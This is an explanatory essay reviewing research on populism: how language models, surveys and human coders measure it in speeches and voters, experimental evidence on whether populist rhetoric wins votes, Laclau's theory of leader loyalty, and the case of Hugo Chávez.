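Gemini greatly overestimated the populism of all six speakers but ranked them in the same order as humans did. So a model can be unreliable on individual sentences and still be good at ranking speeches by how populist they are. That may be enough for researchers comparing leaders, but not for identifying individual populist sentences.

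Reporters routinely call Weidel and Kickl populists, yet the human annotators marked hardly any of their sentences as populist. Chalkidis and colleagues suspect that reporters use the word because of the two politicians' nationalism and nativism, and Mudde also complains that it is used this way. This is only a suspicion, because the study includes just a speech or so from each politician.

### Ten years of Donald Trump

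Chalkidis and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to classify sentences in 713 of Trump's speeches from 2015 to 2025. A sentence scored one point if it was anti-elitist or people-centric and three if it was both, with a bonus when one kind directly followed the other. They divided each total by the number of sentences, though the reported averages only make sense as points per hundred sentences. Trump scored 1.67 in the Republican primaries of 2015–16, 6.30 in the 2016 general election campaign, 2.44 in the 2020 campaign and 1.50 in the 2024 campaign. He was not consistently more populist in swing states. Nearly 40 per cent of his people-centric sentences came in the last fifth of a speech, when a speaker asks the crowd to act.

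They conclude that Trump varies his level of populism for strategic reasons, and that this counts against the view of populism as an ideology. Aslanidis, one of the three, had already rejected that view.

The 2016 peak may be partly an artefact. The researchers trained RoBERTa on speeches from the second half of 2016, the same months in which it found the most populism. It learned to associate populism with the enemies Trump attacked that year, such as Hillary Clinton and the donors, and the campaigns before and after those months all scored much lower. Its F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on the European speeches, so it misses populism expressed in unfamiliar words. If Trump had found new enemies by 2024, the index could have fallen even though he was as populist as ever. Coding a few dozen speeches from 2015, 2020 and 2024 by hand would help settle the question.

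The index also depends on how much Trump talks about other subjects. He likes to wander from his text, and a long digression about a golf course adds neutral sentences that lower the average, however many times he attacks the establishment. According to BYU Magazine's *A Populism Primer*, Hawkins's graders found Trump less populist than many people suppose, and more populist when he kept to his script.

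Even if the fall is real, it doesn't refute Mudde. A socialist who talks less about class in one election than in the last hasn't necessarily stopped being a socialist. The index tracks how much populism Trump chose to voice, which is compatible with both sincere belief and calculation.

Another difficulty, in speeches as in surveys, is that a high score can come from only one part of populism. Chalkidis and colleagues say that a speech must combine people-centrism with anti-elitism to be populist. But on their index, a speech with six anti-elitist sentences in every hundred and no mention of the people would score 6, close to Trump's average at his most populist.

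### Asking voters

Researchers detect populism in voters by asking whether they agree with the ideas in the frame. Most later work builds on the survey questions in *How Populist Are the People?*, which Akkerman, Mudde and Zaslove published in 2014. They asked Dutch respondents how strongly they agreed with statements such as that politicians should follow the will of the people, that the people should make the most important decisions themselves, that elected officials talk too much and do too little, and that compromise in politics is a sell-out. Each respondent's score was the average of their answers. Supporters of the radical-right Party for Freedom and of the left-wing Socialist Party scored higher than other voters, as one would expect if people with very different politics can share the frame.

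Other teams then wrote their own scales, and Populism Observer's *Interview #50 — Team Populism’s Video Project* (2021) mentions a comparison of seven. The scales differ in wording and in how they divide populism into components. Castanho Silva, Clarke and colleagues (2018) explain the scale behind a *Guardian* quiz in a methodological memo. It has three components: praise of the common people and their will, hostility to the elite, and a tendency to see politics as good against evil.

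Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen objected in 2020 to most researchers' practice of averaging a person's scores on the components of populism. Under the ideational definition, a populist must hold every component, so a high score on one can't make up for the lack of another. The three researchers call such a concept non-compensatory.

Suppose a woman scores 5 on anti-elitism, 5 on seeing politics as good against evil, and 1 on people-centrism, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Her average is 3.7, well above the midpoint of 3, so a researcher who uses averages will count her as fairly populist. But she thinks ordinary people are no better than their rulers. If the researcher uses her lowest score instead, she gets a 1 and doesn't count as a populist. A man who scores 4, 4 and 3 also averages 3.7, but his lowest score is 3, so using the lowest score separates two people whom the average treats as identical.

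Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen tested five scales in twelve countries and found that switching to a method that required every component of populism sometimes overturned earlier findings about populist attitudes.

Their objection follows from Mudde's definition, but the minimum has drawbacks. It ignores two of her three answers, so a single misread question or careless answer can decide her score. It also gives the same score of 1 to her and to a contented voter who answers 1 to everything, although they have little in common. One compromise is to multiply the answers and take the cube root, which gives the woman 2.9 and the man 3.6. This separates them without letting a single answer decide the score. Whichever rule researchers choose, they should report whether their findings hold under the others.

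### Populist, or only distrustful?

Someone who has simply lost faith in politicians would agree that elected officials talk too much and do too little. Researchers may therefore have given a new name, populism, to the low political trust they had been measuring for decades.

In a 2020 paper subtitled *Old Wine in New Bottles?*, Geurkink, Zaslove and colleagues used Dutch survey data to compare populist attitudes with political trust and with external efficacy, a person's sense that politicians listen to people like them. They applied factor analysis, which shows whether answers to different questions move together closely enough to reflect a single underlying attitude. The answers fell into three related groups, and populist attitudes helped explain support for populist parties even after the researchers accounted for trust and efficacy.

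Populist attitudes are therefore at least partly distinct from political distrust. This evidence comes from one country, where voters with such attitudes had several populist parties to choose from, but it fits the distinction between a populist and a cynic. The woman who scored 5, 5 and 1 is a cynic because she is distrustful but has no faith in the people.

Populist attitudes and distrust of political institutions go together in most places. Štětka, Brandao and colleagues (2025), in *Have people 'had enough of experts'?*, surveyed 5,000 people in Brazil, Poland, Serbia and the United States at the end of 2022. Populist attitudes were the strongest predictor of distrust in political institutions in all four countries, ahead of belief in false claims about COVID-19. But in Poland and Serbia, people who voted for populists trusted political institutions more than other voters did.

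Štětka and colleagues attribute the differences between countries to local context, including how each government handled the pandemic. A simpler explanation for part of the differences is that people tend to trust institutions that their own side runs. Populists were governing Poland and Serbia at the time, whereas Donald Trump had left office and Jair Bolsonaro had just lost the Brazilian election. The survey took place at one moment, so it can't show whether trust or the vote came first.

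### Supporters of populists in office

Questions that measure hostility to politicians will fail to identify populist voters who trust institutions that their own leaders control. *How Populist Attitudes Scales Fail to Capture Support for Populists in Power* (Jungkunz, Fahey and Hino, 2021) demonstrated this with data on 30 countries from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which asks voters common questions around election time and had recently added some on populism. Populist attitudes, as measured by these questions, explained who voted for populist parties in opposition but not who voted for those in government.

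Most populism scales use the word "politicians" to mean the elite, so they can miss populist voters when a populist is in office. A voter who thinks a corrupt elite has wronged the people, and is delighted that the president is fighting it, has no reason to agree that politicians are the problem. Jungkunz, Fahey and Hino list journalists, academics, bureaucrats and business leaders as the usual targets instead once populists are in office.

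Surveys could ask about those groups too, but that brings back the problem of mistaking half the frame for the whole. Plenty of conservatives dislike the press and plenty of socialists dislike executives, without believing in a single popular will. A survey with such questions would also need to measure the other components, and its scoring would have to keep dislike of journalists from making up for their absence.

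Speeches are easier to judge in this respect because the speaker names the enemy. Erdoğan's ribbon-cutting speech scored 1.73 for populism, even though he was in government when he gave it.

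## Does the frame win support?

Researchers can measure how populist a speech is, but they can't tell from an election whether the speech won any votes. Politicians who use the people-versus-elite frame also take positions on immigration, welfare and taxes, and any of these may attract voters. A French voter who supports Marine Le Pen may believe that a corrupt elite has betrayed the people, or she may only tolerate that message because she wants less immigration.

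Comparing many campaigns doesn't settle whether the frame wins support, because politicians choose when to use it. In *What Is Populism Actually Good For*, Kustov and Dai (2026) revisit their earlier analysis of 4,314 American presidential campaign speeches from 1952 to 2016. Candidates who trailed in the polls used more populist rhetoric, whether they were Republicans or Democrats, incumbents or challengers. Kustov and Dai think these candidates were gambling because they expected to lose with a safer campaign. A simple comparison would make the frame look like a cause of defeat, because candidates such as Barry Goldwater and George McGovern used it when they were already behind and then lost heavily. Donald Trump also used it in 2016, when he was behind in most polls, and he won.

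Voters also choose what they listen to. A party's supporters hear more of its speeches partly because they already support it.

Experimenters avoid these problems by inventing the candidates and writing the speeches themselves. They randomly assign people to read either a populist message or a plain one proposing the same policy, so any average difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the wording.

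### The same argument in two styles

In *Winning Votes and Changing Minds* (2025), Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil report an experiment of this kind, run in March 2022 on 8,890 British respondents to one of YouGov's regular political surveys. Each respondent answered three questions about populist attitudes and gave an opinion on one of nine issues, such as foreign aid or an undersea electricity cable to Iceland. They then saw a photograph and short biography of an invented candidate, and rated on a five-point scale how much they would want to vote for that person. Next the candidate made a populist or a plain argument for or against the policy, and respondents answered the questions about the issue and the candidate again.

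One of the issues was a surcharge for immigrants who use the National Health Service. In the populist argument for it, the candidate said that "hard-working British people built the NHS" and attacked "heartless, lazy bureaucrats and out of touch politicians". In the plain argument, the candidate said that immigrants put an additional burden on the service, and called on the government to protect it and the taxpayer. Both arguments used the same sentence to state the policy.

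Kollberg and colleagues estimate that the populist version reduced support for candidates by 0.057 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread, with a standard error of 0.024. The penalty is small, and the uncertainty is large relative to it. A 95 per cent interval adjusted for the small number of issues (nine) runs from about −0.11 to just below zero.

The frame made no detectable average difference to opinions on the issues themselves. A plain argument moved opinion by 0.075 of a standard deviation in the direction it argued, and a populist one moved it by 0.001 more (interval about −0.05 to +0.06). That interval is wide compared with 0.075, so the frame could still make an argument noticeably stronger or weaker.

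These averages combine groups that reacted differently. Populist arguments changed minds on the issue more than plain ones did among people who had liked the candidate from the biography alone, and less than plain ones did among people who had disliked the candidate. Respondents with weak populist attitudes clearly marked candidates down for populist talk. The roughly 18 per cent with strong populist attitudes did not, though they didn't clearly reward it either. Agreeing with the candidate's policy did not reduce the penalty.

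The penalty may not be for populism alone. Kollberg and colleagues used phrases like "British people" because politicians in both main British parties talk that way, but a line that praises the British for building the health service and complains that immigrants can use it immediately is nationalist as well as people-centred. Some respondents may have been reacting to the nationalism, or to the rudeness of "lazy". The researchers reply that nobody can describe politics as a struggle between good and evil without strong words. That seems right, but it means their experiment can't separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the insult. They also warn that the effect on candidates may be larger than in real life, because people easily change their minds about somebody they have just encountered.

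### Choosing between two candidates

Most of the other evidence comes from conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between two candidates whose features vary at random. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a candidate's chance of being picked, averaged over the other features.

Neuner and Wratil ran an early set of experiments on representative samples in Germany and published them in *The Populist Marketplace* (2022). The candidates had lists of political priorities, some of them populist, and positions on issues such as immigration and redistribution. According to the summary in *Populism and Candidate Support in the US* (Castanho Silva, Neuner and Wratil, 2023), some people-centred priorities attracted voters, but anti-elite ones did not. Voters with populist attitudes responded no more strongly to either kind than other voters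 did, and the candidate's positions on redistribution and immigration influenced them more.

When the three researchers repeated the experiment in the United States, populist voters again picked candidates for their policies. But a slightly different set of populist appeals worked there, which is a reason to look at each component of populism separately, according to the American Political Science Association's summary of the study.

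To test something closer to a speech than a list of priorities, Dai and Kustov (2023), in *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric*, put populism into short campaign messages paraphrased from real ones. In April 2022 they recruited 1,004 Americans through Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each respondent saw four pairs of candidates in their own party's primary for the House of Representatives and chose one from each pair. The researchers used primaries because most respondents would have picked their own party's candidate in a general election.

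In Dai and Kustov's *Online Appendix*, a candidate might say that "the corrupt Washington elites only listen to special interests", complain more mildly that politicians talk too much and do too little, or express trust in a mostly honest Congress. For the other half of the frame, a candidate might claim that the people all share the same values, promise to listen to all their different voices, or promise to do what is best for America "even if the people disagree".

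Candidates who shared the usual position of the respondent's party on immigration were 7.7 percentage points more likely to be chosen, with an interval from about 5 to 10, and those who shared its economic position were 6.7 points more likely. The populist features did far less:

| Feature of the message | Effect on being chosen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moral attack on the Washington elite | +1.7 points | −1.0 to +4.4 |
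| Milder criticism of Washington | +1.0 | −1.7 to +3.7 |
| One people with shared values | +0.8 | −1.7 to +3.3 |
| A diverse people, all of whom deserve a hearing | +1.3 | −1.4 to +4.0 |

The first two rows use a candidate who defends Washington as the comparison, and the last two use one who promises to rely on experts or overrule the public. These are unattractive positions in a primary, so it is odd that respondents hardly minded them. Inattention might explain this, but the same respondents noticed the policies, and Dai and Kustov got similar results when they kept only attentive respondents.

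Because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, Dai and Kustov tested whether each effect lay within four points of zero, which they considered the smallest effect that would matter politically. They concluded that all of them did, but the result for the moral attack on the elite was close. Tests of this kind normally use a narrower 90 per cent interval, and on the rounded figures in the appendix its upper end is almost exactly four. The sample was also too small to show much about the whole frame. The separate estimates add up to an advantage of nearly three points for a message with every populist element over one with none, which the experiment couldn't distinguish from chance.

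The respondents were also unusual in that 78 per cent had a college degree, compared with 37 per cent in a benchmark national survey, and 58 per cent were Democrats.

### Staying at home

All of these conjoint experiments forced people to choose, but voters in an election can also stay at home. A speech can therefore help a candidate by getting existing supporters to vote, even if it converts nobody.

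Suppose 100 people agree with a candidate, and a fiery speech raises the number of them who would vote from 60 to 65. A forced-choice experiment would show all 100 choosing the candidate both before and after the speech, because it also counts people who would not vote. The researcher would conclude that the speech had no effect.

Kustov and Dai therefore ran a new conjoint experiment, published in *Research & Politics* in 2026, in which respondents could abstain. It was a registered report, so they made their hypotheses public before collecting the data. Populist rhetoric again had no meaningful effect on which candidate people chose, while a candidate whose policies suited the respondent was 27 percentage points more likely to get the vote. But abstention was about 1.5 percentage points lower when at least one of the two candidates was a populist. The drop came mainly from respondents who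 already held populist attitudes and saw a candidate whose policies they liked.

Kustov and Dai call the effect small but statistically significant, though their summary gives no confidence interval. The effect on real turnout could well be smaller, because saying in a survey that one would vote is much easier than voting.

Still, the result fits what happened in Britain, where the frame worked best on people who already liked the candidate. It also has some support from real elections. *Mobilization and the Strategy of Populism* measures populism in the speeches and websites of candidates in the 2016 presidential election and the House elections of 2018 and 2020. It reports evidence that populism mobilises voters, and finds that outsiders in close races use more of it where people are economically insecure. As usual with election data, the candidates didn't choose their rhetoric at random,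 which weakens this evidence.

A change of one or two points in turnout can decide a close race, but it is too small to explain how a party grows from 5 to 25 per cent of the vote.

### Praise for the people, attacks on the elite

The experiments above mostly suggest that the frame does little to win votes, but a wider survey of the evidence is more favourable. *Populism and Vote Choice*, a manuscript that pools 22 studies from ten countries, estimates that messages combining both halves of the frame raise a candidate's support by four points, with an interval of roughly two to six. The 22 studies do not include the British experiment.

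That estimate rests on only ten results, which differ a lot. One small American study found a gain of 31 points, but according to the manuscript this could be an artefact of the sample size and of how the answers were converted into votes. The other nine range from a loss of one point to a gain of nine. Populist messages gained four to six points in Italy, Spain and France, and nothing in Germany or Denmark.

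The manuscript also pools the studies that tested the two halves of the frame separately. People-centred appeals raised support by five points (roughly +3 to +7), and anti-elite appeals changed it by −1 point (roughly −5 to +3). So praise for the people alone raises support about as much as the full frame, which suggests that attacking the elite adds little. The two pools contain different studies, so the comparison is rough.

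People-centrism alone is not populism. In Dai and Kustov's experiment, promising to listen to a diverse people won at least as much support as claiming that the people are all alike, but only the second is part of the populist frame. So voters may simply like politicians who say they will listen.

The pooled figure of −1 averages over very different attacks, so it does not show that attacking elites never works. The manuscript gives estimates, in percentage points, for each appeal in the German experiments and the American repeat, with standard errors of one or two points. The labels for the appeals are the manuscript's own.

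| Appeal | Germany (Neuner and Wratil) | United States (Castanho Silva and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-elite: "corruption" | +1, −1, +1 | +3 |
| Anti-elite: "party" | 0 | +6 |
| Anti-elite: "overthrow" | −11, −6, −10 | −1 |
| People-centred: "citizens" | +4, +3, +2 | +2 |
| People-centred: "democracy" | +3, +3, +14, +14 | 0 |

Americans rewarded attacks on the parties. Germans were indifferent to these attacks and strongly disliked the appeals labelled "overthrow". In another German experiment, candidates lost 19 points when they attacked the economic elite and nine when they attacked the political elite. The manuscript suggests that Germans react badly because their country had no strong populist parties for much of the twentieth century. The word "overthrow" may also explain the reaction. Populists usually present themselves as reformers of the system, and a voter could reasonably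 hear a promise to overthrow something as a threat to democracy.

The effect of these appeals also depends on voters' own attitudes, according to the manuscript, although neither Neuner and Wratil nor Dai and Kustov found this pattern in their separate studies. People-centred appeals gained eight points among respondents with strong populist attitudes and four among the rest. Among respondents hostile to the elite, whatever they thought of the people, people-centred appeals gained nine points and anti-elite appeals only one. Voters hostile to the elite therefore seem to respond better to praise for the people than to attacks on the elite. Pooling studies makes such differences easier to detect, because single studies rarely have enough respondents in each group.

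By contrast, Bos and colleagues (2020) tested messages in 15 European countries and found that blaming the political elite for people's problems was the most persuasive element, especially among respondents who felt that people like them were getting less than they deserved. Dai and Kustov count this among several studies with evidence that morally charged attacks on the elite work. Some of those studies found that the attacks worked best on people low in agreeableness, the tendency to be cooperative and trusting.

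The two sets of results are fairly easy to reconcile. Kollberg and colleagues point out that in most experiments like Bos's, the message comes from the media, an institution or an anonymous expert instead of a politician, and the researchers measure outcomes such as agreement with the message, which are only indirectly related to votes. A voter can agree that politicians are to blame and still not want to vote for the politician who says so, since he is one of them. Politicians who praise the people don't have this problem.

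Another 15-country experiment, by Andreadis and colleagues (2019), did measure voting intentions. Its effects varied so much between countries that looking for a single European answer is probably a mistake.

### Bad people or bad circumstances

A candidate can attack the elite without saying why it failed. Busby, Gubler and Hawkins (2019) studied this part of the frame in the United States by varying how respondents thought about the causes of political problems. In a dispositional explanation, the cause is the character or intentions of the people responsible, and in a situational one, it is their circumstances.

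A situational explanation for a town losing its hospital is that admissions fell and the money ran out, while a dispositional one is that the people in charge never cared about the town. Busby, Gubler and Hawkins found that dispositional blame made people more likely to support populist candidates than situational blame did. According to Castanho Silva and colleagues, the size of the effect depended on respondents' populist attitudes.

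The two experiments gave people different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the weak results for anti-elite speeches. Dai and Kustov's respondents read a candidate's accusation. Busby, Gubler and Hawkins used what *Populism and Vote Choice* calls an elaboration task, which led respondents to consider a problem in a particular way, and the manuscript leaves their study out of its pool for that reason. People may resist an accusation in a campaign speech but accept one they have worked out themselves. If so, a populist candidate would gain most where voters already blame the elite, and would do less to create that blame. Nobody has tested the two methods side by side, so this is a guess.

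Busby, Gubler and Hawkins argue that populist rhetoric works best when voters can connect the issue to "actual widespread failures of government". A story about a callous ministry should win more support in a town that has just lost its hospital than in one whose hospital has just expanded.

Blame can affect more than votes. In a study from Ecuador cited by Kollberg and colleagues, Bessen (2024) found that populist frames can make people more accepting of executive actions that undermine democratic institutions. It is unclear from the study whether the president who takes such actions also gains votes from the frame.

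### What voters read into the frame

All these experiments assume that a researcher can change the populist wording and leave everything else the same. Fabian Neuner, who designed some of them, has since questioned this. He told the psychology news site PsyPost that his own work and other conjoint studies suggest people are drawn to populists' policies rather than to the thin frame. The PsyPost article, *Populist appeals often signal ideology even when no policies are mentioned*, reports his newer finding that voters often infer the policies from the frame. A respondent who reads that corrupt insiders have betrayed hard-working people may conclude that the candidate also wants less immigration, though the candidate hasn't mentioned it. Neuner's academic article on the problem is *Can Thin Populism Be Manipulated Without Manipulating Host Ideology*.

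In *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang found that talk against elites could stir up hostility towards minorities in the United States. In a second study, about countries competing for American jobs, nationalist language made people more hostile to those countries, but populist language didn't. They conclude that listeners have learned to associate elites with minorities because American politicians so often attack both.

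If they are right, an experiment that adds a populist sentence to an otherwise empty profile measures the effect of the frame together with that of whatever policies each respondent imagines. That could inflate the frame's effect among people who like the imagined policies and turn it negative among those who don't, which is roughly the split that Kollberg and colleagues found. Their candidates took a position on only one issue, which left respondents much to guess. Dai and Kustov's candidates stated their views on immigration and the economy, which left less to guess, and the frame had almost no effect on anybody. We would expect this difference if much of the frame's effect came from the policies that voters associate with it. But the two experiments also differ in country, sample and wording, so the comparison is only suggestive.

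### Repetition, real leaders and crises

A more basic complaint is that reading one paragraph by an invented candidate is very different from living through years of Hugo Chávez's rallies and broadcasts. A populist's supporters hear the frame hundreds of times from a politician they already know, often when the country is in trouble, so an experiment could miss most of the frame's effect.

Kollberg and colleagues argue that small survey effects may accumulate with repetition. This is a reasonable assumption, but it doesn't necessarily favour the frame, because the effect they found was a penalty, which would accumulate too. Opponents also respond when the frame is repeated in political competition, whereas the survey respondents heard from only one side.

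The objection that the experiments leave out real leaders is stronger. Kollberg and colleagues deliberately omitted real politicians and party labels because one survey message is unlikely to change people's views of a politician they have known for years. They found that liking the speaker made populist arguments more persuasive even when the speaker was a stranger shown in a photograph, and they expect a larger difference for politicians whom voters already know. Attachment to a real leader might therefore account for much of the effect that the experiments miss. However, the little direct evidence is discouraging for the frame. Aguilar and Carlin (2017) tested populist appeals on behalf of Roxana Miranda, a real Chilean politician, and found a gain of three points with a standard error of three, which is compatible with no effect.

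Crises probably matter as well. Hameleers and colleagues (2018) compared European countries and found that the effect of populist messages depended on conditions such as unemployment and the strength of populist parties. The most striking case is an experiment by Gonthier and Guerra (2022) on participants in France's Yellow Vest protests, which began in 2018 over fuel taxes. In the figures collected by *Populism and Vote Choice*, people-centred appeals gained 23 points among them and anti-elite appeals gained 14, compared with five and about zero in the pooled studies. The protesters had a fresh grievance against a president they saw as the embodiment of the elite. They had also chosen to protest, and an unusually large share of them held populist attitudes, so the experiment shows how strongly the frame can affect people who are already angry, but not that it made them angry.

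Researchers have also tested messages against a populist campaign in a real vote. In September 2020, Italians voted on whether to cut their parliament from 945 members to 600, a reform that the populist Five Star Movement had championed as a blow against a privileged political class. *Fighting Populism on Its Own Turf* describes an experiment in which Galasso, Morelli, Nannicini and Stanig showed online video ads against the cut close to a million times in 200 municipalities and compared the results with those of other municipalities. One video rebutted the populist argument for the reform, and the other turned the blame on the populist politicians themselves.

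The advertisements reduced turnout and votes for the reform. They seem to have worked mainly by persuading some of the reform's supporters to stay at home. The effects were larger in places with high unemployment, few graduates and a history of voting for populists. The reform still passed easily nationwide.

In the 2022 general election, the populists behind the reform won fewer votes in the municipalities where the videos had been shown, but so did the traditional parties. The gains went to Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, which the researchers class as a rising populist party. A follow-up survey found that people in those municipalities had become more interested in politics and less trusting of political institutions. Discrediting one set of populists apparently did not reduce demand for populism and may have increased it.

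Town-level results can't show that the people who stayed home in 2020 were the ones who voted for Meloni in 2022. It is also surprising that a few weeks of online advertising would still affect an election two years later, and the finding needs to be replicated in another country before anyone relies on it heavily.

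## How does distrust of institutions become loyalty to one leader?

Distrust alone doesn't make voters loyal to a particular politician. Italian voters who turned against one set of populists after 2020, for example, seem to have moved on to another party. Yet Hugo Chávez, Juan Perón and Donald Trump all won personal loyalty, meaning support that persists when a leader's policies, party or results change. Experiments with invented candidates can't show how they won it, so researchers rely on a theory of how one leader's name comes to unite separate complaints, evidence from the careers of a few leaders, and some experiments on single steps of the process.

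### Three requests and one culprit

In *On Populist Reason* (2005), the Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau considers what happens when people's requests go unanswered. He imagines migrants from the countryside who settle in shantytowns on the edge of an industrial city. Some ask the authorities for housing, others for clean water, and others for a school.

If the city builds the houses, the rehoused families have no special reason to care about the school. If it ignores everybody for years, the families notice that their neighbours' demands have not been met either. Laclau calls the bond that forms between such demands a chain of equivalence. The only link between the demands for houses, water pipes and schools is that the same authorities have failed to meet them.

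Families without water can blame the city's water department as long as they campaign only for water. When they join residents who need housing and schools, no single office is responsible for all three problems, so the joint campaign needs a larger culprit, such as "the oligarchy". Laclau stresses that people cannot infer from the demands themselves that an oligarchy is responsible, so a speaker has to supply that explanation. Once the residents accept it, their complaints about particular departments become a general distrust of institutions.

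Without a shared culprit, protests tend to stay small. Laclau cites the historian George Rudé's study of the Corn Riots of 1775 around Paris. The riots spread from town to town by example, but the rioters targeted bakers, millers and prosperous farmers and did not think of overthrowing the government. They had not yet encountered the idea of popular sovereignty, which later united the poor and the middle classes against a common enemy.

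The campaign also needs a name. Laclau's example is Solidarity, the Polish trade union. Its symbols first stood for the particular demands of shipyard workers in Gdańsk, and later for everyone who opposed the regime. Suppose the shantytown's slogan is "water". It can stand for the houses and the school too, as long as everyone knows the story. When laid-off factory workers and overtaxed shopkeepers join, "water" no longer covers everyone's demands, so the organisers switch to "justice", which each group understands as its own demand. Laclau calls a word like this an empty signifier. On his account, the vagueness that critics often mock in populists helps hold the coalition together, because a precise slogan would drive many of its members away.

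### From a word to a person

Laclau thinks the name that holds a coalition together tends to become the name of a leader. The less its members have in common, the more they depend on that single name, and he argues that "the extreme form of singularity is an individuality". He also borrows the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea that a name is not a shortened description, so "George W. Bush" would still refer to the same man if he had never gone into politics. Laclau doesn't put it this way, but this suggests why a leader is a more durable symbol than a promise. A movement named after its leader can change its policy on rents and keep its name, whereas one called "Lower Rents" is in trouble when rents rise.

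Laclau moves too quickly from one symbol to one person. A flag or the word "justice" can also be a single symbol, and he says only that the shift to a leader happens "almost imperceptibly", which does not explain why it happens. He also chose his own historical examples, so they can't show how often unanswered demands lead to loyalty to a leader rather than resignation.

Laclau limits his claim. He notes that Nelson Mandela symbolised a nation while his movement remained quite pluralist. He also denies that love of a leader can hold a group together for long on its own, since soldiers don't enlist out of love for the commander-in-chief, even if that love may unite them later. Vega (2021), in *On Populist Illusion*, still objects that Laclau treats the leader's body as something out of the ordinary. Kusumoto (2025), in *On the Ambiguities of Laclauian Populist Leadership*, quotes Koen Abts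 and Stefan Rummens, who call populism "proto-totalitarian" because it relies on the fiction of a unified people embodied in a leader.

The political scientist Caitlin Andrews-Lee has a plainer explanation of why people attach themselves to a leader. In *Caitlin Andrews-Lee on Charismatic Movements and Personalistic Leaders* (2021), an interview for Democracy Paradox, she describes how Perón became important to Argentine workers before he was president. He openly recognised their suffering, then gave them rights they had never expected, followed by higher wages, holidays and homes. Her account explains why workers would care about Perón, while Laclau's explains how he could also matter to people who weren't workers.

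### Hugo Chávez, from 1989 to 2012

Venezuelans had many unanswered demands in 1989. On 27 February, after the government raised fuel prices and bus operators raised fares, people rioted and looted shops in and around Caracas, and soldiers and police killed hundreds. The rioters had no leader or programme. Like the French crowds of 1775, they had reasons to be angry but did not agree on who was to blame.

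Chávez became known on 4 February 1992, when he was a lieutenant colonel whose coup had just failed. The government put him on television to tell the other rebels to surrender. He spoke for about a minute, took responsibility for the revolt, and said that its aims had not been achieved "for now". At carnival a few weeks later, parents dressed their children in red berets like his. Most Venezuelans knew hardly anything about his policies, but they had seen him accept blame, which they weren't used to seeing politicians do.

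In his inaugural address of 2 February 1999, Hugo Chávez traced Venezuela's troubles to a moral crisis in the 1970s, which he said had led to the economic crash of 1983, the riots of 1989 and the military revolts of 1992. On this account, a voter who had lost her savings and a voter who had lost a son in the riots were both victims of the corruption of the two parties that had shared power since 1958.

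Chávez chose as his symbol Simón Bolívar, the leader of Venezuela's independence from Spain, and the constitution of 1999 renamed the country the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela. Nearly every Venezuelan admired Bolívar, so invoking him committed Chávez to very little. Supporters soon called themselves *chavistas*, and Chávez encouraged them to see no difference between him and themselves. At a rally on 23 January 2010 he demanded absolute loyalty to his leadership on the grounds that he was not an individual but a people. In his last campaign, in 2012, he told supporters that they were Chávez too.

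Chávez also talked to them without going through a party or a newspaper. His Sunday programme, *Aló Presidente*, began in May 1999 and once ran for more than eight hours. Viewers could ring up about a leaking roof or an operation, and Chávez might order a minister to deal with it on air. In Laclau's shantytown, residents send such requests to the council. When the president answers them personally, help looks like his gift, and the minister gets the blame if none arrives.

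*‘Warming Up’ to Populist Leaders*, a survey study of Argentina and Spain, suggests why a leader's hours of chatting might matter. It argues that people who see a leader as warm also see him as well-intentioned and even as part of the people, and that this raises his standing, particularly among citizens who feel unrepresented. But people who already like a leader are likely to call him warm, so the surveys may not show which came first.

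Chávez deliberately broke rules in public. When he took the presidential oath in 1999, he swore on what he called a "moribund" constitution, in front of the politicians who had served under it. On 20 September 2006, he told the United Nations General Assembly that George W. Bush was the devil and that the lectern still smelled of sulphur. Diplomats were appalled, which his supporters could take as proof that he hadn't joined the establishment.

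When policies failed, Hugo Chávez usually blamed enemies. On 8 January 2010 his government devalued the currency, which makes imported goods more expensive. Two days later, on *Aló Presidente*, he accused shopkeepers who raised prices of speculation and told the National Guard to go into the streets and stop them. But some of his enemies were real, and supporters who remembered 2002 had some reason to believe him in 2010. Opponents had overthrown him for two days in April 2002, soon after he dismissed state oil company executives on air while blowing a referee's whistle, and the United States had been slow to condemn the coup. He also did not always blame others. When he narrowly lost a constitutional referendum in December 2007, he accepted the result and said he had failed "for now", repeating his words after his own coup attempt in 1992.

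A leader in office needs enemies because opposition to them holds supporters' separate demands together. Laclau illustrates this with the Chartists, who campaigned for workers' political rights in Britain in the 1830s and 1840s and blamed all social evils on a corrupt state. In the 1840s that state began passing more humane laws on housing, health and education. The Chartists had condemned everything the state did, so they had no way to tell a good law from a bad one. Their supporters' demands separated again, and the movement broke up. If Chávez had calmly met the demands of one group after another, he might have lost their coalition. This is an inference from Laclau's theory, and Chávez's career can't confirm it, because he took every step in the process and we can't tell from his success which of them mattered.

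### Why a known liar can seem authentic

Sociologists have tested the idea that voters can take rule-breaking as proof of sincerity. *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) examines why voters would call a politician authentic while knowing that he lies. It distinguishes lies about things only the speaker can know, such as Bill Clinton's denial of an affair, from lies that everybody can recognise, such as Trump's claims about the size of his inauguration crowd. A politician who conceals an affair is pretending to respect the rule against lying, while one who says something plainly false is defying it. People who think the establishment uses such rules to keep them quiet may enjoy the defiance. The liar also makes himself unwelcome among the powerful, so he seems unlikely to betray his supporters.

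In January 2017 the researchers recruited 424 people online and told them about a college election. Participants ranked some paintings and were told they had one of two personality types, which the researchers had in fact assigned at random. One candidate, a member of the student government, had one type. His rival, an outsider who wanted to lift a campus ban on alcohol, had the other. Half of the participants read that the insider had ignored a student who needed help with financial aid, and that he knew the debate's moderator. The other half read that he had gone out of his way to help the student.

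The outsider then criticised research linking alcohol on campus to sexual assault. In the honest version, he said correctly that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. In the lying version, he made the same claim although participants knew that a journal had published the research, and he added that the professors behind it had a "radical feminist agenda". Participants rated how authentic he was from 1 to 7. In a second study, with 400 people, the rule-breaker belonged to the traditional group on campus, and the college administration either was or was not siding with newcomers against that group. The table shows the ratings from participants who shared the rule-breaker's type.

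| Situation | Honest version | Lying version |
|---|---|---|
| Insider neglects students | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| Insider helps students | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Administration sides with newcomers | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Administration respects tradition | 4.72 | 3.68 |

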